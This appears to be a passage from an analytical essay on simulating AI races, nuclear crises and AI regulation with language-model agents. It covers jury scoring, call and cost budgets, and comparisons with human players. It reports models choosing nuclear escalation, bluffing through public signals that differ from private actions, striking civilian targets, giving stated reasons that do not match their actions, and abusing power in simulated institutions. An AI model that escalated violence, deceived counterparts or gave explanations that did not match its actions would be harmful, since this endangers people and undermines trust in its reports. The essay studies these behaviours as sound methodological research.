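In the simulation, language models make choices for the companies but not for the United States and China. The two countries have the same three resources as the companies and the same four values (time horizon, transparency, tolerance of risk and democratic tendency), but their resources grow according to rules, and lobbying and the third jury shift their values. The American government therefore can't decide to take over a lab. The designers can schedule a partial nationalisation and watch how the companies react, which is useful, but they can't use the simulation to learn whether a government would do it. In RAND's game, by contrast, only the governments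 make choices.

All three juries include Claude, GPT and Gemini. Three of the four players, all except DeepSeek, are therefore judged by a panel that has a version of the same model on it. This may or may not favour them, but a modeller could easily remove the doubt by using other judges. The designers have already had to replace two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with stronger models because they struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce the resource limits.

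### What the test runs found

The designers ran the simulation a few dozen times, for three turns each. They haven't done a statistical analysis and don't claim to have found a long-term equilibrium, so their observations are best read as hypotheses.

A scheduled breakthrough in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) seemed to encourage openness, and nationalisation encouraged companies to hoard resources. Claude consistently improved most relative to its starting position. No company finished with twice the runner-up's score, the designers' threshold for a dominant win.

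Runs with more messages between companies also had more cooperation and higher prosperity scores. Messages may well help, since a simple communication channel raised cooperation among language models from 0 to 96.7 percent in an earlier experiment that the designers cite. But the players in the race could always send messages, so the runs with many messages may be those in which the players were already inclined to cooperate. The juries also reward honest communication, which alone could raise the scores of companies that send more messages. To separate these explanations, the designers would have to switch the channel off in a random half of the runs and measure cooperation without a jury. They would also have to allow lying, because players in the current version always tell the truth about their actions.

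The most important observation for a modeller is that the companies' behaviour depended on how they were scored. Each company's total combines a formula that favours resources with the jury's mark for conduct, and the designers can change the weight of each part. Companies bought computing power and invested when the formula had more weight, but sent more honest messages and competed less aggressively for chips when conduct did.

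Suppose that buying chips raises a company's formula score by 10 points and lowers its conduct score by 8. If the formula makes up 70 percent of the total and conduct the rest, the purchase raises the total by 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 points. If the formula makes up 30 percent, the purchase lowers the total by 5.6 − 3 = 2.6 points. Buying chips raises the total only when the formula's weight is above about 44 percent.

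The designers can turn a race into restraint by changing a weight, but that weight doesn't correspond to anything a government can change, and nobody knows its value for a real lab. The designers also think the weights should vary with the scenario. If a run about nationalisation uses different weights from a run about a breakthrough, the weights alone could produce the difference between their results.

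Choosing the score's weights is the same problem as deciding whether being the only fast lab is worth 4 or 2. Using a language model doesn't remove the need for a utility, because the score supplies one. That utility is less visible than a payoff table because the model's training also influences what it does. A race could come from the score's weights, the model's habits or the situation the designers meant to study, and they would need to vary all three to find out which.

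### Counting the calls

The main computing cost is the number of times the program has to consult a language model. Suppose every company makes one call per turn and no jury asks for a revision. Three jurors then review four proposals, and each of the other two juries makes three calls:

4 + (4 × 3) + 3 + 3 = 22 calls per turn

This assumes that a juror can score all the companies in one call, so 22 is a minimum. If every company used both of its revisions, there would be three rounds of proposals and reviews, and the total would be 54.

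A proper study might use 50 turns, 100 repeats and four scenarios, or 20,000 turns and 440,000 calls. If a call uses 5,000 tokens and a provider charges $5 per million (both invented figures), the study costs $11,000. Each turn has at least four stages, because reviews can't start until the proposals are finished and the later juries can't start until the actions are. At ten seconds per stage, a 50-turn game takes 33 minutes, and 400 games run one after another take about nine days. Running many games at once would shorten this a lot.

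A research group can afford that, and the number of calls grows only linearly with the number of actors. A turn with *n* companies takes 4*n* + 6 calls, so nine companies need 42. Making the two governments players as well would raise this to 50.

More precise estimates cost more because they need more runs. If a fifth of runs end badly, 100 runs estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points. Getting to within 2 points takes about 1,540 runs, the same number as for simpler simulations. For a single setting, those runs would take 1.7 million language model calls and cost $42,000. A sensitivity analysis with 200 settings would take 339 million calls and cost $8.5 million. A simulation whose agents follow simple rules could complete the same number of runs in minutes on one processor.

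The modeller therefore has to save runs for where they're most needed, and the choice of weights, prompts and models adds many more settings to test.

### Crises with more data

Published studies of military crises have better records, though their samples are still fairly small. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The AGI race simulation borrows loosely from this design. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

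Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move, and then choose a public signal and a private action. The signal can differ from the action, so a model can bluff. Actions range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides move at the same time, and the side that escalates further generally gains territory. With three phases for each of two players, 329 turns need at least 1,974 calls, less than half a percent of the 440,000 above.

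Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended. This made a large difference to who won.

| Model | Wins and losses, open-ended | Wins and losses, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games, which its opponents learned to exploit, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have called it cautious.

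These records are suggestive at best because there were so few games. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a split at least as uneven as 0 from 4 and 6 from 8 would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The deadlines also belong to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain the difference. Payne acknowledges both limits but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause.

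Anyone who simulates an AI race should take seriously the possibility that a stated deadline changes how language models play. A modeller might add "the game ends in 2030" to "the first company to reach AGI wins" just to keep the runs short, but the addition changes how the race is described. Human players in *Intelligence Rising* also behaved recklessly on the last turn, so a deadline effect isn't unique to machines.

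A rule about accidents also had a strong influence. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating it by one to three steps, and it told only that model about the change. Models chose or triggered all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action and the accident rule escalated it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A modeller who counted only outcomes would rank GPT-5.2 as the most dangerous of the three models.

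The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. They therefore left out a kind of move that helped end a real nuclear crisis in 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. The prompts may partly explain this. They gave one side the role of aggressor, and in one game Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

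*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used more runs and more actors. Six fictional countries fought an air war over 14 turns, and each could take up to three of 30 actions per turn. One language model played all six countries in each run. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 each had 30 runs, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. With one call per country per turn and one more per turn to summarise events, the 90 runs needed about 8,800 calls.

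| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per run (95% interval) | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | about two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | about one-sixth |

The number of strikes differed statistically significantly only between LLaMA and Gemini. Changing the region did not clearly change that number, and the models did not differ significantly in how often they hit targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports. So 30 runs per model are enough to detect a fourfold difference but not a twofold one, at least for events this variable.

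The average expected death toll from strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are rough because they come from a few historical cases, but the trend is a reason to distrust simulations that stop after three turns.

Drinkall simulated six countries, rather than the eight in an earlier study, to save computing costs. This shows that adding countries can still be expensive when every agent consults a language model. Half of the 30 available actions were military strikes, which Drinkall warns may have encouraged aggression. The AGI race simulation could have a similar bias, because most of its seven actions help a company gain resources or influence.

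### A regulation game with a known answer

It is hard to say whether a model played a nuclear crisis correctly. A small game with a mathematical solution provides a clearer comparison. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, a study from the group behind the evolutionary race game, used language models to play a user, a developer and a regulator. The user trusts the AI product or avoids it, the developer complies with safety rules or doesn't, and the regulator is strict or lenient. (An LLM is a large language model.)

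Each player gains 4 if the user adopts a safe product. Complying lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. Being strict lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5 in one version of the game and by 5 in another, but the regulator earns a bonus for catching an unsafe developer.

Suppose the user always trusts. A developer gets 3.5 by complying, 2.5 by cutting corners under a strict regulator, and 4 by cutting corners under a lenient one. Once developers comply, the regulator does better by being lenient, because it has nobody to catch and saves the cost of enforcement. Developers can then gain by cutting corners, so good behaviour by all three is unstable.

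Now suppose the user trusts the product only if the regulator is known to be strict. If enforcement costs 0.5, a strict regulator facing a compliant developer gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, while a lenient one gets nothing because the user stays away. The regulator therefore stays strict and the developer complies. If enforcement costs 5, a strict regulator gets −1, so it does better being lenient and the user stays away. *Trust AI Regulation?* reaches a similar conclusion with evolving populations, where conditional trust leads to safe development as long as regulation isn't too expensive.

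The table compares this prediction with what the language models usually did when they played the conditional-trust game once. "Good" means that the user trusts, the developer complies and the regulator is strict, and "bad" means the opposite of all three.

| Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Good | Bad |
| High | Bad | Mostly good | Bad |

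Each model agrees with the theory in one of the two cases, and the models disagree with each other in both. A regulator would conclude from GPT-4o that publishing regulators' reputations builds trust, and from Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral, that it destroys trust.

Playing ten rounds instead of one changed the results again. GPT-4o moved closer to the theory's single-round predictions, as its developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so. Mistral Large, which had been very pessimistic in the one-round game, became more trusting. When the researchers gave the players personalities, such as a cautious user or a lenient regulator, both models mostly produced the bad outcome, even when enforcement was cheap. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that fixing the personality could make results easier to reproduce. The similar results could also mean that the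 two models share a bias when given personalities.

The researchers offer two explanations for the departures from theory. The models may have absorbed real attitudes from their training data, including distrust of institutions, which would make them more realistic than the equations. Or they may handle payoffs badly and rely instead on associations with words such as "regulator". The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A first test would be to rename the players A, B and C while keeping the payoffs the same. If the behaviour changed, the names would be partly responsible for it, though this wouldn't show that the associations were accurate.

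This study also shows that a model can have sophisticated players and still lack detail. Each of the three agents represents the average of a whole population, so developers can't compete with each other and users can't choose between products. Buscemi and colleagues list both as limitations. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds media commentators, who can investigate developers and so influence whom users trust, but it still doesn't distinguish one lab from another.

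### Whose decisions the game records

Supporters of this method argue that language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, including histories, speeches and works on strategy, and can apply it to situations that no modeller anticipated. Payne found that the models reasoned about reputation, bluffing and windows of opportunity in terms that scholars of international relations would recognise. He thinks such simulations could explore crises thousands of times, but only if researchers first calibrate them against human reasoning.

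One objection is that a game may reveal the character of the model instead of the actor it plays. Payne's reply to a different criticism supports this objection. Critics might say that his two leaders, loosely based on the superpowers of the early Cold War, primed the models to act out that history. He answers that three models given the same profiles behaved very differently, and that each kept its style whichever leader it played. This answers the charge of priming well, but if Claude plays a cautious president and a risk-loving premier in much the same way, we learn more about Claude from the game than about presidents and premiers.

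This problem is worse in the AGI race simulation, because each model plays only its own developer. If Claude does well, the reason could be Anthropic's position in the game or Claude's skill at playing it. The designers report that newer versions of a model outperformed older ones. The company's situation presumably hadn't changed, so at least some of the score depends on which model is playing. DeepSeek's model also kept making its company more transparent and democratic, apparently against its assigned profile, and the designers aren't sure why.

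There is little reason to expect a developer's model to share the developer's strategy. Companies train their models to be useful to customers, so a ruthless company can produce a polite chatbot. The text about Anthropic in Claude's training data may be more relevant, but GPT and Gemini were probably trained on much of it too.

To help separate the effect of the role from the effect of the model, the designers could rotate the models over four sets of runs so that each plays every company once. If Anthropic behaves the same way whichever model plays it, the role is controlling the behaviour, but if the behaviour follows Claude to other companies, the model is controlling it. The full study would need 1.76 million calls instead of 440,000. Even a clear result in favour of the role would show only that the models represent Anthropic similarly, and that representation might be wrong.

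Some evidence suggests that the choice of model needn't dominate. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put language models in charge of government institutions, such as a treasury and a parliament, and used a separate model to look for abuses of power. They compared three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal. The share of runs with at least one governance failure was:

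| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that the system of government mattered more than the model, except for models that failed almost everywhere. This is encouraging for comparing institutions, since a comparison can be right even if every failure rate is too high. Both GPT-5 mini and Claude did best under the socialist rules, which spread authority and oversight widely. But the two models did worst under different systems, and judging by the percentages, each combination was probably run only about ten times. The researchers also warn that the labels don't describe real governments and that the software running the simulation may have shaped the results.

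### What human players add

Researchers have to give people and a model the same decisions to find out whether the model can stand in for them. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did this with national security experts, using a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. The last weakness would be serious in simulating an AI race, because differences between labs are the main reason to model them separately.

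*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of graduate students in four exercises, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group represented one actor and chose economic, security and political actions from short menus. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 percent (Grok) and 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. Three of the exercises had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent.

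The menus had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students' choices 17 to 33 percent of the time. The best models clearly did better than that in the first round, but it's doubtful whether any did in the second.

The drop may exaggerate how far the models diverged from people. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again. The published prompt asks one model to decide for all the actors in both rounds in a single answer, so it received no results between rounds. A fairer test would give each actor its own model and reveal the results after each round.

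It would also need a second group of students for each role, to show how often two groups of people playing the same country agree. A model that matched one group 54 percent of the time would be as good a stand-in as another group if the two groups agreed only half the time, but a worse one if they agreed 90 percent of the time.

The comparison found that all six models tended to explain their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. They seldom gave openly adversarial reasons, even though every model chose more severe actions in the second round. GPT-5.2 gave some of the most cooperative explanations, yet it used nuclear weapons in every deadline game that Payne ran. A modeller therefore can't rely on the tone of a model's explanations to predict how a lab would behave under pressure.

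A model's stated reasons also don't reliably show what caused its decisions. Payne's tournament produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which a simulation that outputs only numbers can't provide, but the reasons did not always fit the actions. Claude described a limit short of all-out war and kept to it. In open-ended games, however, GPT-5.2 repeatedly explained that its restraint was failing and then continued it. To learn what caused a decision, the modeller still has to change one part of the prompt and run the game again.

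Students and security experts are also imperfect substitutes for a lab. A language model usually gives a single answer, even though factions within a company may disagree. None of these comparisons used people who run an AI company, or checked a model's choice against what a lab or government later did. A researcher could in principle run such a check by describing a lab's situation just before a known decision and asking several models to predict it, using only decisions made after the models' training data ended. There would be few cases to test, and each new generation of models would need new ones.

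These doubts matter much less when the language model is the subject of the study. Drinkall tested models because armed forces are considering them as advisers, so a finding about LLaMA's choice of targets is useful even if a general would have chosen different ones. If labs or governments let AI systems make some of their decisions, a simulation could use the actual system to represent those decisions. The modeller would still need to know which decisions people had handed over, and to which version of the system.
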